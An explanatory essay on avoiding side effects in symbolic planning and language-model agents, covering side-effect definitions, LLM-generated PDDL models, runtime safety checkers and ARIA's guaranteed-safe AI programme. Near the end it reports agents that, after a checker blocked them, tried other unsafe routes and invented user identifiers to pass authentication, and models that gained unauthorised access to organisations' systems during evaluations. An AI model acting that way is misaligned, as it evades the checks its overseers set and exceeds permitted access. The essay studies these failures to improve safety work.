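The declarations serve the same purpose as the lists of effects in a planner's domain model. The checker likewise misses any effect they omit, such as the cancellation notice a calendar tool sends to every guest when it deletes a meeting.

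## Side effects in symbolic planning, from 2021

Researchers designed most side-effect penalties for Markov decision processes, often with agents that learn by trial and error. A planner already has a list of what each action changes, so it can count a plan's side effects before the plan is carried out. Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and others in Canada began to develop this idea in 2021, and *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gave it formal definitions and algorithms. Klassen and colleagues suspect that planning researchers had overlooked the problem because people usually build planning models by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects.

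### Counting changed fluents

Klassen and colleagues define side effects exactly for STRIPS models. Let I be the initial state, G the goal and *s* the state at the end of the plan. The plan's fluent side effects are:

- every fact that is true in *s* but belongs to neither I nor G
- every fact that is true in I but false in *s*

A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible. In the freezer problem, only three of the eleven facts change on either route:

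| Fact | At the start | After the route through B | After the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot-at(A) | true | false | false |
| robot-at(C) | false | true | true |
| freezer-on | true | false | true |
| Changed facts | | 3 | 2 |
| Fluent side effects | | 2 | 1 |

The robot's arrival in C is the goal, so it does not count as a side effect. The planner chooses the long route, although nobody has written a constraint about the freezer. But if the model has no fluent freezer-on, each route changes two facts and has one side effect, so the routes tie. A planner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter route then sends the robot through B.

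The count compares only the first and last states, so it works like a restore constraint on every fact in the model. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's two-phase planner, this planner compares complete plans, so it cannot commit to the route through B too early.

However, the count gives every fact equal weight. Suppose the doors from D to E and from E to C start closed, and the robot can open doors but not close them. The long route now has three side effects and the short one still has two, so the robot goes through B and switches off the freezer to avoid leaving two doors open. Klassen and colleagues mention that a modeller could give some fluents more weight, but somebody would then have to single out the freezer again.

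Amodei and colleagues object that such an agent would also resist changes made by other people. Klassen and colleagues point out that this objection matters less here, because classical planning assumes that other people make no changes.

To find fluent-preserving plans, Klassen and colleagues compile the problem into one with action costs. When the robot reaches C, it can take a special action that ends its movements. The planner must then take one of two bookkeeping actions for each of the ten facts that are not in the goal. One is free and available only if the fact has its initial value, and the other costs 1 and is available only if the value has changed. The long route therefore costs 1 and the short route costs 2, so a planner that minimises cost returns the long one. Ten facts can be processed in more than 3.6 million orders, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance.

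### Protecting what other agents can do

Whether a side effect is bad often depends on whom it affects. If a robot still has the screwdriver when it finishes a job, this may be convenient for the robot but not for anyone else who needs the screwdriver. Klassen and colleagues therefore define two further kinds of side effect for places that several agents share, where the planning agent acts first and another agent acts afterwards.

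A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but cannot reach it from the final state. It has a policy side effect if a particular policy of that agent would have reached the goal from the initial state but does not reach it from the final state. A goal side effect makes every policy for reaching that goal fail, but a plan can make one policy fail and leave the agent another way to reach the goal.

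For example, suppose the freezer's owner may want ice cubes later. If the owner can restart the freezer after the robot has gone through B, they can still make ice, so there is no goal side effect. But if the owner's policy is just to put a tray of water in the freezer, the policy fails.

The planner receives a list H of goals, each with the agent who might pursue it, and a weight *w* for each entry. It looks for the plan π with the lowest score:

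score(π) = Σ *w*(Ĝ, *i*), summed over the pairs (Ĝ, *i*) in H for which agent *i* can no longer reach goal Ĝ after π

If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent will be *i* with goal Ĝ, the best plan maximises the chance that the next agent can still achieve its goal. The score for policies has the same form.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, though not by the route it had planned.

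To protect policies, the compilation uses regression on the other agent's plan. For each step of that plan, regression gives the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still work, much like the kernels in STRIPS. If any of these conditions holds at the end of its own plan, the planner can mark the policy as preserved without penalty. Otherwise it incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

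Protecting goals is more complicated because the other agent may use any plan. After the first agent finishes, a special action copies the value of every fact. The planner then takes the role of each other agent in turn, tries to reach that agent's goal, and restores the copied values before the next attempt. In effect, it must solve one planning problem for each goal on the list.

### What the experiments found

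Klassen and colleagues tested the methods on the wildlife domain and on adapted versions of three competition domains about air travel, painting floor tiles and storing crates. In the wildlife problem, counting changed fluents did not help the animals at all:

| What the planner minimised | Fluent side effects | Policies blocked, out of 3 | Goals blocked, out of 3 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
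| no side effects | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| blocked policies | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 s |
| blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

The planner that counted fluents reduced the number of changes by four, but it counted an oily cell on the beaver's path the same as one that no animal needs. In one of the tile problems, this method reduced the fluent side effects from six to two but made things worse for others by blocking a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

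Across ten distinct problems, ordinary plans blocked 40 of the 52 listed policies, plans that minimised changed fluents blocked 33, and plans that minimised blocked policies blocked 11. The evidence for protecting goals is thinner because in seven of the ten problems the ordinary plan blocked no goals, which left nothing to improve. In the other three, the number of blocked goals fell from six to one. Klassen and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on the domain.

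Ordinary planning took at most half a second per problem, while the other methods took between about 5 and 164 seconds, plus compilation time. To see how the methods scale, Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a storage problem by adding irrelevant ones. Compilation time rose from about one second to about fifty, because their program grounds all the actions first. They suggest compiling the general action descriptions directly, as later compilers for PDDL3 do.

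The methods have other limits. They consider only what other agents can do immediately after the plan and do not cover agents who act during it. They also depend on the list H, so a robot that protects the listed goals may disrupt the environment further and prevent unlisted goals.

Still, listing goals is probably easier for people than listing harms. An owner who enters "serve ice cream tonight" doesn't need to think of the cable, the plug or the fuse. The planner protects whatever the goal depends on, as long as the model includes that dependency.

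Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning. When their agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on how much reward others can expect from the state it leaves behind, weighted by a "caring coefficient". In one test, cooking contaminates a kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that considers only its own future abilities, as under the reachability penalties, cleans the kitchen but does not disinfect it, so the next cook cannot use it. The considerate agent takes one extra step to disinfect it. In another test, two agents take turns building boxes. With a moderate coefficient, the first agent returns a shared key with little loss of reward. With a high coefficient, it also carries materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two falls. The method also needs a probability distribution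 over what other agents value, and if this is wrong, the agent may do harm while trying to help.

### Incomplete goals and learned models

All three planning methods count only changes that the model predicts. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect more broadly, as any change *in the real world* that the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This includes the tripped fuse, which a planner that counts changed fluents would miss.

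Their position paper concerns models that a program learns from data. When people build a model by hand, they usually develop it together with the goal, so the goal covers the parts of the model that matter. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may know much less about it. Klassen and colleagues describe six situations that can lead to an incomplete goal, illustrated here with the freezer:

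1. The model is right, but the person does not know or does not think of the side effect. The owner asks the robot to go to C and forgets about the cable.
2. The person misunderstands what a fluent refers to. The owner takes freezer-on to mean that the freezer is cooling, but the learned fluent tracks only its indicator light.
3. The person does not know which fluents exist. The model contains freezer-on, but the owner has never seen the list.
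4. The model has no fluent for the side effect, so the owner cannot directly forbid it.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on this. The owner sees that no move affects the freezer and leaves it out of the goal.
6. The person expects the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

They argue that a person who had built the model by hand would be less likely to end up in the first three situations. The sixth may become more common if learned models bring planning to untrained users, or if programs generate goals from instructions in ordinary language. This is plausible, but the position paper has no experiment comparing the goals people write for learned and handmade models. A goal that fits a handmade model can also be unsafe. Klassen and colleagues say that such a model may include only the effects relevant to the goal.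 In that case, the goal and the model fit together because both omit the freezer.

Their argument also gives some reason for hope, because a learned model meant for general use may have a very large vocabulary, with fluents for vases, cables and freezers that the goal never mentions. A planner could then detect when a plan would change one of these and either avoid the change or ask about it, which would help in situations 1, 3 and 6.

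If the vocabulary is too small, people may still be able to help by choosing between plans. In 2012, Nguyen, Kambhampati, Do and others proposed that a planner that doesn't fully know its user's preferences should offer several different plans. Klassen and colleagues observe that a user who knows about an effect missing from the model could avoid it by choosing among these plans. An owner who sees one route through B and another through D and E can reject the first because of the cable, even if the model contains neither cable nor freezer. But this takes effort for every plan, and it does not help with a fuse the owner doesn't know about.

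### What a learner would have to observe

The hopeful half of the argument depends on how a learned model could come to include a fluent that no task has required. Stern and Juba's safe learning method does not cover this, because it takes the fluents as given. A robot might instead invent its own fluents from camera images of past errands, all of them trips from one room to another.

The learner can form the fluent only if the images show some difference between a running freezer and a stopped one, such as an indicator light. The records must also include both cases, because a light that is on in every image looks like a permanent feature of the room. So the freezer must have stopped at least once while the robot was recording, either by accident or in a deliberate test.

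To predict the effect, the learner must also connect it with the right action and condition, which requires records of the robot entering rooms with and without a cable. If the light went off once, on a day when the robot was in B and the oven was running, the data do not determine which of these mattered.

Even with such records, the learner may drop the distinction, because it can find routes between rooms without a symbol for the freezer. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for learning more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires.

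There is some evidence that autoencoders can help agents avoid side effects. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, which encourages it to retain details that no task has used. Alamdari and colleagues report that Turner and others later used an autoencoder to compute a single auxiliary reward for attainable utility preservation, and that this method avoided side effects well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment than the earlier grid worlds. But an autoencoder can reconstruct only what its input contains, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider some incompleteness inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, whether people or machines built it.

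A larger vocabulary can also make the simplest measure worse. A learner that keeps everything will have fluents for patches of sunlight and the hands of a clock. Since the robot is the only source of change in classical planning, the learned model may include these changes as effects of the robot's moves. More of them occur on the long route because it takes more time. If two more patches of sunlight have moved by the time the robot arrives, the long route has three side effects and the route through B has two.

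The measures based on other agents do not have this problem, because a moving patch of sunlight rarely prevents anyone from reaching a goal. A rich vocabulary is therefore most useful together with a list of those agents' goals. The vocabulary is also more likely to reveal common, visible side effects than rare ones, which may include the most serious.

### Changes to what people know or believe

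*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines its title term as changes to the knowledge or beliefs of people or other agents that an AI system's objective did not specify. The system may cause a false belief, for example by moving something without anyone noticing. It may also cause ignorance, as when a person no longer knows where an object is.

Even a true belief can lead to harm. In one of their examples, set during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that a shopping mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and catches the disease.

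Suppose a robot moves the food from the kitchen freezer to one in the cellar. The food stays frozen, so the plan satisfies the constraint "always food-frozen", but the owner opens the kitchen freezer and concludes that someone has stolen the food. If the robot leaves a note, the owner knows where to look. In a model with fluents only for the food and the freezers, the trajectory is the same with or without the note, so no state constraint or count of changed fluents can distinguish the two cases.

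Klassen and colleagues extend the method of *Be Considerate* to a person who cannot see everything. The robot's extra reward now depends both on the state it leaves behind and on what the person has observed, since this determines what the person will do next. They tested it in a small simulated kitchen against a robot that ignores the person and a robot that assumes the person sees everything. The table gives the reward the person loses because of the robot:

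| Test | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | the person fails | 0 | 0 |
| D: the robot can knock over a "wet floor" sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: an open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

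In tests A to C, the robot borrows dishes and utensils from different cupboards. The considerate robot puts each item back where the person expects it, although this takes longer. The robot that assumes perfect sight puts everything in the cupboard that would be quickest for a person who knew where things were. In test D, the same robot knocks over the sign because a person who could see the water would not need it.

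These results show that the idea can work, but Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave them to the robot. The method also has no explicit representation of beliefs. It discourages a false belief only if the belief reduces the person's reward, so it cannot penalise deception itself.

A more direct approach in planning is to add fluents for beliefs. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use an existing translation that turns statements such as "Alice believes that the freezer is on" into ordinary fluents. A planner can then prefer plans after which everyone's beliefs are true. In the largest test problem, with eight agents who can move about and tell one another secrets, this preference lengthened the plan from 7 actions to 32. The longer plan satisfied 60 of 128 preferences. The maximum was 64,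 because nobody can believe both a statement and its opposite.

Belief fluents have the same weakness as other fluents. The modeller has to list how each action affects what people believe, including who can see or hear the action. If the owner watches the robot through a window that the model omits, the planner will predict the owner's beliefs incorrectly. The translation also scales poorly for beliefs about other beliefs, such as Alice's belief about what Bob believes.

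In 2024, the group applied its work on other agents to how an AI system should serve people with different values. *Being Considerate as a Pathway* (2024) proposes that such a system should try to preserve other agents' ability to act, for the collective good. *Pluralistic Alignment over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests that the system could reflect different people's values at different times.

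### The search for a benchmark

The standard planning benchmarks cannot show whether a planner avoids side effects, because they are built on the assumption that the model is complete and the goal includes everything people want. In a 2022 position paper, Klassen and colleagues therefore called for safety benchmarks for symbolic planning, like those that already existed for reinforcement learning. They also suggested competitions in the slides for a talk on the paper. As of October 2026, no such benchmark seems to have become established, though several related tests cover parts of the problem.

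*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) is about language models that plan tasks for robots. Its problems use hard PDDL3 constraints, such as the rule about fragile blocks, so somebody has already identified the harm and the planner only has to follow the rule.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) comes closer to the sixth situation. It tests whether language models account for physical safety when they translate a person's command into PDDL, then uses a conventional planner to check whether the result yields a valid plan. In this setup, the language model that writes the problem has to identify the danger, rather than the planner that solves it.

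*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a test of office agents with email, calendars and tickets, has the most similar definition. It counts every change an agent makes as damage, except those the user authorised and a few bookkeeping changes, so task authors list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Across the eleven models, the share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although every model achieved the user's goal in at least 85% of runs. But the benchmark tests language-model agents, and it records whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did.

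A similar test for symbolic planners would have to run each plan in a simulator with more fluents than the planner's model. If the test scored plans using the planner's own model, a planner whose model lacked freezer-on would get a perfect score for sending the robot through B.

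## Language-model agents and verified world models, 2023 to 2026

Until recently, a planner's domain model was either written by a person or derived from records of past actions. Language models are a third source. Their training data include many descriptions of freezers, cables and fuses, so they may list an effect that the owner would have forgotten. They may also leave out the effect that matters, and the planner will then certify the short route without warning.

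### Domain models written by language models

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), by Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, describes an early attempt to build world models with a language model. The language model wrote PDDL from descriptions in ordinary language, then corrected errors reported by VAL, a program that checks PDDL files and plans. VAL cannot check whether a real cable would switch off a real freezer, so people still had to judge whether the PDDL was right, which limited how much the researchers could evaluate.

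Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, replaced the human judges with a reference model for each domain. They collected 103 planning domains and wrote a plain description of each, which named every predicate and action but did not spell out preconditions or effects. Sixteen language models had to supply the preconditions and effects themselves. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both without a chance to correct syntax errors. Hu and colleagues examined the errors by hand and found that most were omitted preconditions or effects.

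The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are listed). In the freezer problem, the move action has three effects: the robot is in the new room, it is no longer in the old one, and the freezer turns off if there is a cable. A language model that lists only the first two has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 score is 80%. That is well above the best result in the benchmark, but the list omits the effect needed to protect the freezer.

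Hu and colleagues also tried using a language model to find the errors. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's κ = 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Language models have improved since then, and newer systems let them test their own work. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a whole planning problem, including the predicates, from a short text. The agent can check the syntax, run a planner and edit the files until it accepts the result or runs out of attempts. It can also send the plan to a second language model, which is given the original text but not the PDDL and checks for steps that make no sense.

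Laule and colleagues then ran each plan in a simulator that the agent had never seen. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, 95 of 106 plans worked, or 89.6%. In nine cases, the planner found a plan that failed in the simulator, compared with 28 cases without the second language model. A few of these failures may come from the step that translates plans into the simulator's format, which went wrong for about 2% of plans from correct models.

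Many of the failures occurred in a new domain where a robot arm moves rings between pegs. The generated model often omitted the rule that a ring under another ring cannot move, so the planner pulled rings out from the bottom of a stack. The reviewer detected this error, and success in this domain rose from 40% to 93.3%.

The simulator exposed these omissions because they stopped the robot from finishing its task. It counts a plan as successful if every action is possible and the final state satisfies the goal, so the short route would count among the 89.6% even if it switched off the freezer. Laule and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the generated models are equivalent to the true ones.

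Writing the initial state and the goal is a separate task, and early results were poor. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid problem files in 96.1% of cases on one benchmark, but only 24.8% of its files matched the meaning of the text. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. They warn that verification based on such a file gives false assurance.

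Translating only the goal is much easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six language models on goals written by video game testers, and all six were right more than 92% of the time. Some errors came from ambiguous wording and others from things the domain model could not represent.

A system that repairs faulty problem files can also favour the wrong reading. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that reviews such files to prefer an interpretation that leaves the problem executable over one that does not, unless the text clearly rules it out. This is sensible when an unsolvable problem usually means a mistake in the file. But if the owner's text leaves open whether there is a second cable in D, only the reading without that cable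 gives the planner a safe route. The instructions then favour that reading, even though the correct answer may be that there is no plan.

### Whether tests catch the omissions

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a domain model can pass all its tests and still be wrong. The study used 12 competition domains with preconditions and effects randomly added or removed. The tests for each faulty domain are plans that must work and plans that must fail at a particular action because it is not applicable there.

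An older repair program, which does not use a language model, finds the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test, but on average it made only 41% of the true corrections. Sometimes a different change satisfies the same tests, and some errors do not affect any test plan.

The best language model, GLM 5.2, did much better without seeing the tests. Given only the faulty domain, it made 83% of the true corrections, with an F1 score of 0.87 against 0.49 for the repair program. It had to infer what each action should do from the names of the actions and predicates. Renaming freezer-on to p17 would not change a planner's plan, but it would remove a language model's best clue. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain because its designers had given everything misleading names.

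However, the domains repaired by GLM 5.2 passed only 82% of their tests on average, and 6% in one domain. Giving language models the tests raised the best average to 92%, which DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved. Names and tests therefore provide different information, and combining a language model's suggestions with a program that enforces the tests looks promising. Neither names nor tests help with a missing fluent, because the repairs are not allowed to add new predicates.

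The kind of test also matters. In the correct freezer model, the robot can drive through B, so the short route is not a plan that must fail. To expose the missing effect, a tester could add an action make-ice that requires freezer-on and include the plan "go through B to C, then make ice", which must fail at its last step. A tester who has not thought of the freezer has no reason to write such a test.

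*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* evaluates a generated domain in both directions. Let *P* be a set of plans from the true domain and *P*′ a set from the generated one. The score is:

½ · (share of *P* that works in the generated domain + share of *P*′ that works in the true domain)

A generated domain that permits too much can score well on the first share and badly on the second. Suppose the generated freezer model omits the effect on the freezer, and the goal is for the robot to be in C with the freezer on. If only plans that visit no room twice count, the true domain has one plan, the long route, while the generated domain has two. The first share is 1 and the second is 1/2, so the score is 0.75. If the goal is only to reach C, both domains have the same two plans and the score is a perfect 1. Even the two-way test detects an omitted effect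 only if a goal or precondition in the test problems depends on that effect.

Computing this score also requires the true domain. A search procedure using the small language model gpt-5-mini produced at least one correct version of every domain in the study, but an owner with several candidates and no true domain to compare them with would not know which one was correct.

Software tests have a similar gap. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) examined 136 attempts by language models to edit programs where the original developer had deleted some code. Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 33.7% had kept that code. Some of these may be valid alternative repairs, so this is not an error rate, but the tests did not distinguish attempts that deleted the code from those that kept it.

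### Predicates that a language model invents

Klassen and colleagues hoped that learned models would have larger vocabularies than handmade ones. Language models make this easy. One can add the predicate food-frozen to the freezer model even if no training record shows the food thawing, though someone still has to connect the predicate with the world.

In *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), a language model writes a domain model, and the system tests plans in a simulation and compares the observed effects with the predicted ones. This works for predefined predicates because each has a classifier, a program that determines whether the predicate is true in the simulation. Predicates that the language model invents have no classifiers, so the system assumes their definitions are correct and relies on the language model to notice mistakes.

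In the terms of the transfer proof, the invented predicate has no abstraction map. The language model may correctly output the statement that food thaws some hours after a freezer stops, and the planner can use it. But the robot cannot determine whether food-frozen is true in the kitchen unless somebody gives it a thermometer and a rule for interpreting its readings.

### Rules checked before each action

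Many language-model agents do not use a planner or a domain model. They choose one tool call at a time, so a constraint has no predicted trajectory to restrict. A safety rule can instead apply to each call just before the agent makes it.

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, one or more conditions and a response. For example, the event may be a financial transaction, the condition that the amount exceeds a limit, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. In plain words rather than AgentSpec's own syntax, a rule for a household agent might be:

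```
event:      the agent is about to call switch-off(device)
condition:  device is the freezer
response:   ask the owner before going ahead
```

The conditions are predicates that a program evaluates when the event occurs. Other responses are to block the call, record it, or make the agent examine its own decision. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code. In tests, it eliminated all hazardous actions by robots and all rule violations by self-driving cars. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

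Agent-C, another system in their review, enforces rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a customer to authenticate before the agent reads the customer's data. It translates the rules into first-order logic. While the language model is writing a call, a solver checks which continuations would satisfy the rules, and the system blocks the others. The agent therefore produces a permitted call, whereas AgentSpec intervenes after the agent has chosen one.

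With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 77.4% to 100%. GPT-5 also completed slightly more of its tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%, probably because an agent can carry on when it receives a permitted alternative but may get stuck when it receives a refusal.

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), expresses its rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The rules can therefore express the same kinds of condition as PDDL3's trajectory constraints. The basic propositions in RoboGuard's rules represent the actions that the robot can take in its current environment.

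Unlike a plan checked in advance, a rule checked at run time can use the current state of the world if its condition reads a sensor. It then does not matter whether the initial description was true or whether a cleaner has moved something since. But the rule still has to identify the harmful call, so somebody has to know what the call does.

### When a permitted call does harm

Suppose the household agent can also switch off whole circuits, and the freezer is on circuit 4 with the hall lights. The owner asks it to turn off everything in the hall. The agent calls switch-off-circuit(4), which is not the event that triggers the rule, so the freezer stops. Adding this event to the rule would not be enough, because the rule's condition tests a device and the call contains only a circuit number. The owner would also need a new predicate that looks up which devices each circuit supplies.

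The vocabulary limit applies here too. Rules written in a language without a predicate for what a circuit powers can only forbid every call that switches off a circuit, require confirmation for every such call, or allow them all. Requiring confirmation is often reasonable if the owner knows about the wiring and does not receive so many requests that they approve them without looking.

A score of 100% means that the agent satisfied all the rules in the test. Harmful actions did not reduce the score if the benchmark had no rule against them.

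An agent may also respond to a blocked call by looking for another way to reach the same goal. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. After a refusal, they tried other unsafe routes, and some invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

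The invented identifiers show that an agent can satisfy a rule with false input if the checker tests only whether an identifier is present. This resembles an untrue initial state, except that the agent supplies the false fact. To catch this, the checker would have to compare the identifier with an independent record.

A planner returns no plan if none satisfies all its constraints, but an agent that works without a world model has no comparable reason to stop.

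Dantas and colleagues also note that the guarantees from runtime checkers cover at most a few steps. Suppose a rule allows the agent to cut the mains only while the generator is running. The generator has petrol for ten minutes and the repair takes an hour, so the freezer loses power even though every call satisfies the rule.

ProbGuard addresses this by estimating how likely a violation is from the present state. It models recorded runs as a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each other state. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. For household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. Its forecasts depend on how well the states and the recorded runs represent the situation, so if no run included an empty petrol tank, the chain provides no basis for predicting one.

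These figures come from a small body of research. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The finding about blocked actions comes from a single study.

A checker can sometimes order tests before it approves or rejects a command. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes a separate unit that receives a robot's planned commands but not the user's request, so the user cannot persuade it to approve them. In one example, a user asks the robot to put a metal cube into a shipping container, but the description does not say whether the cube is aluminium or uranium. The unit can order a physical test with a scale or a Geiger counter, and it drops the command if the result is unsafe or remains unclear.

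The unit estimates how likely a test result is to change its decision and how much that change would matter, and runs the test only if its estimated value exceeds its cost. The slides report no measurements of how well this works. The idea would help when the checker has flagged a fact as unknown, such as whether there is a cable in D. But if nothing in its knowledge suggests that circuit 4 might supply a freezer, it has no basis for ordering a test.

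### Guarantees from a world model, a specification and a verifier

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues made the more ambitious proposal of returning to explicit models and making them detailed enough for advanced AI systems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

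A classical planner with the constraint "always freezer-on" is a very small example. Its domain model is the world model, the constraint is the specification, and the check of the trajectory is the proof. The larger proposal also covers continuous quantities, random events and systems that contain neural networks, where proofs are much harder to find.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the best-funded attempt to develop these methods. It set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

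ARIA has since changed the programme's work and purpose. According to a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director at the time thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected for the next phase of machine-learning research, because many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that £18 million set aside for this research went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

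Under the new plan, large numbers of AI agents will write models, specifications and proofs, and a small trusted program will check them. The first application is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among possible later applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### How the proposal deals with a wrong model

Ammann states that the results are guarantees "relative to a formal model", and the programme has several ways to deal with errors in that model. One is to represent uncertainty in the model. The modelling language should allow both Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown.

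Suppose an owner suspects that the door between E and C trips the fuse, but knows only that the probability is between 0.1% and 20%. A cautious guarantee must assume the worst value, 20%. If the owner accepts a risk of at most 5%, the verifier rejects the long route. This is over-approximation applied to probabilities, and it has the same drawbacks and limits.

Specifications can also be probabilistic. Ammann's example is an upper limit on how much a plan may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If there is a 1% chance of a power cut during the robot's errand, an absolute limit of 0.5% would rule out every plan, including staying in A. A limit on the additional risk would permit a route that raises the total from 1% to 1.2%. The comparison works only if doing nothing is an acceptable baseline, which it is not for an agent driving a car.

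The programme also plans to check at run time whether observations fit the world model. In some applications, a monitor could hand control from the main controller to a backup, and the proof would cover the monitor and both controllers. As with ModelPlex, this helps only if the monitor detects the deviation in time. The proof for the backup also rests on a model, and if the same person omitted the faulty fuse from both models, the backup may send the robot through the same door.

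As AI agents take over more of the proofs, people can concentrate on the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The domain-repair results give this idea some support, because a language model found many errors that the tests had missed. But a reviewer still has to find out which suspected omissions are real.

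Choosing cybersecurity as the first field may be the best answer, since a model derived from a program's text can be complete in a way that a model of a house cannot. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that a proof can hold for a working machine, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or power grids, where nobody has the equivalent of the program's text.

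### Objections to the proposal

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification gives strong guarantees only about systems of symbols, and that most of the AI threats that worry people involve physical systems too complex to model well enough. The conditions in the transfer proof make the first point precise. The second point is empirical, and its force varies by field. It is a strong objection to a proof that a new molecule will harm nobody, but a much weaker one to a proof that a program never reads past the end of a file.

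Supporters can defend an explicit model without claiming that it is perfect, because critics can see what it assumes and a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens. Testing a system without a model leaves many of the same assumptions unstated, such as the assumption that test conditions resemble those in use. This seems a good reason to prefer an explicit model to none, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee about the world.

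Ammann's thesis makes a similar distinction in its plans for scientific modelling. It suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness in fields such as climate research and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain. Consistency is worth checking, but a consistent model can still be wrong, as the faulty fuse showed.

Another difficulty is scale. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software task may take hundreds. ARIA expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, which is plausible given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics and programming. However, easier proofs would not make the formal models more accurate. In one study in the review, GPT-5 classified whether plans conformed to their specifications with an F1 score of 96.3%, using formal models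 generated from the plans, but nobody had verified that those models accurately represented the plans.

A proof also has to apply to the system actually in use, and Ammann lists among the programme's open problems how to give someone who did not produce the proof good reason to believe that it does. The same problem arises for the environment in which the system runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in which the company had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

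Formal reasoning from a false description of this kind would only have derived more conclusions from it. Testing the assumption independently, before the system starts and again while it runs, can reveal the error. But somebody first has to recognise that the assumption needs testing, and the assumptions that everyone involved takes for granted are the easiest to overlook.
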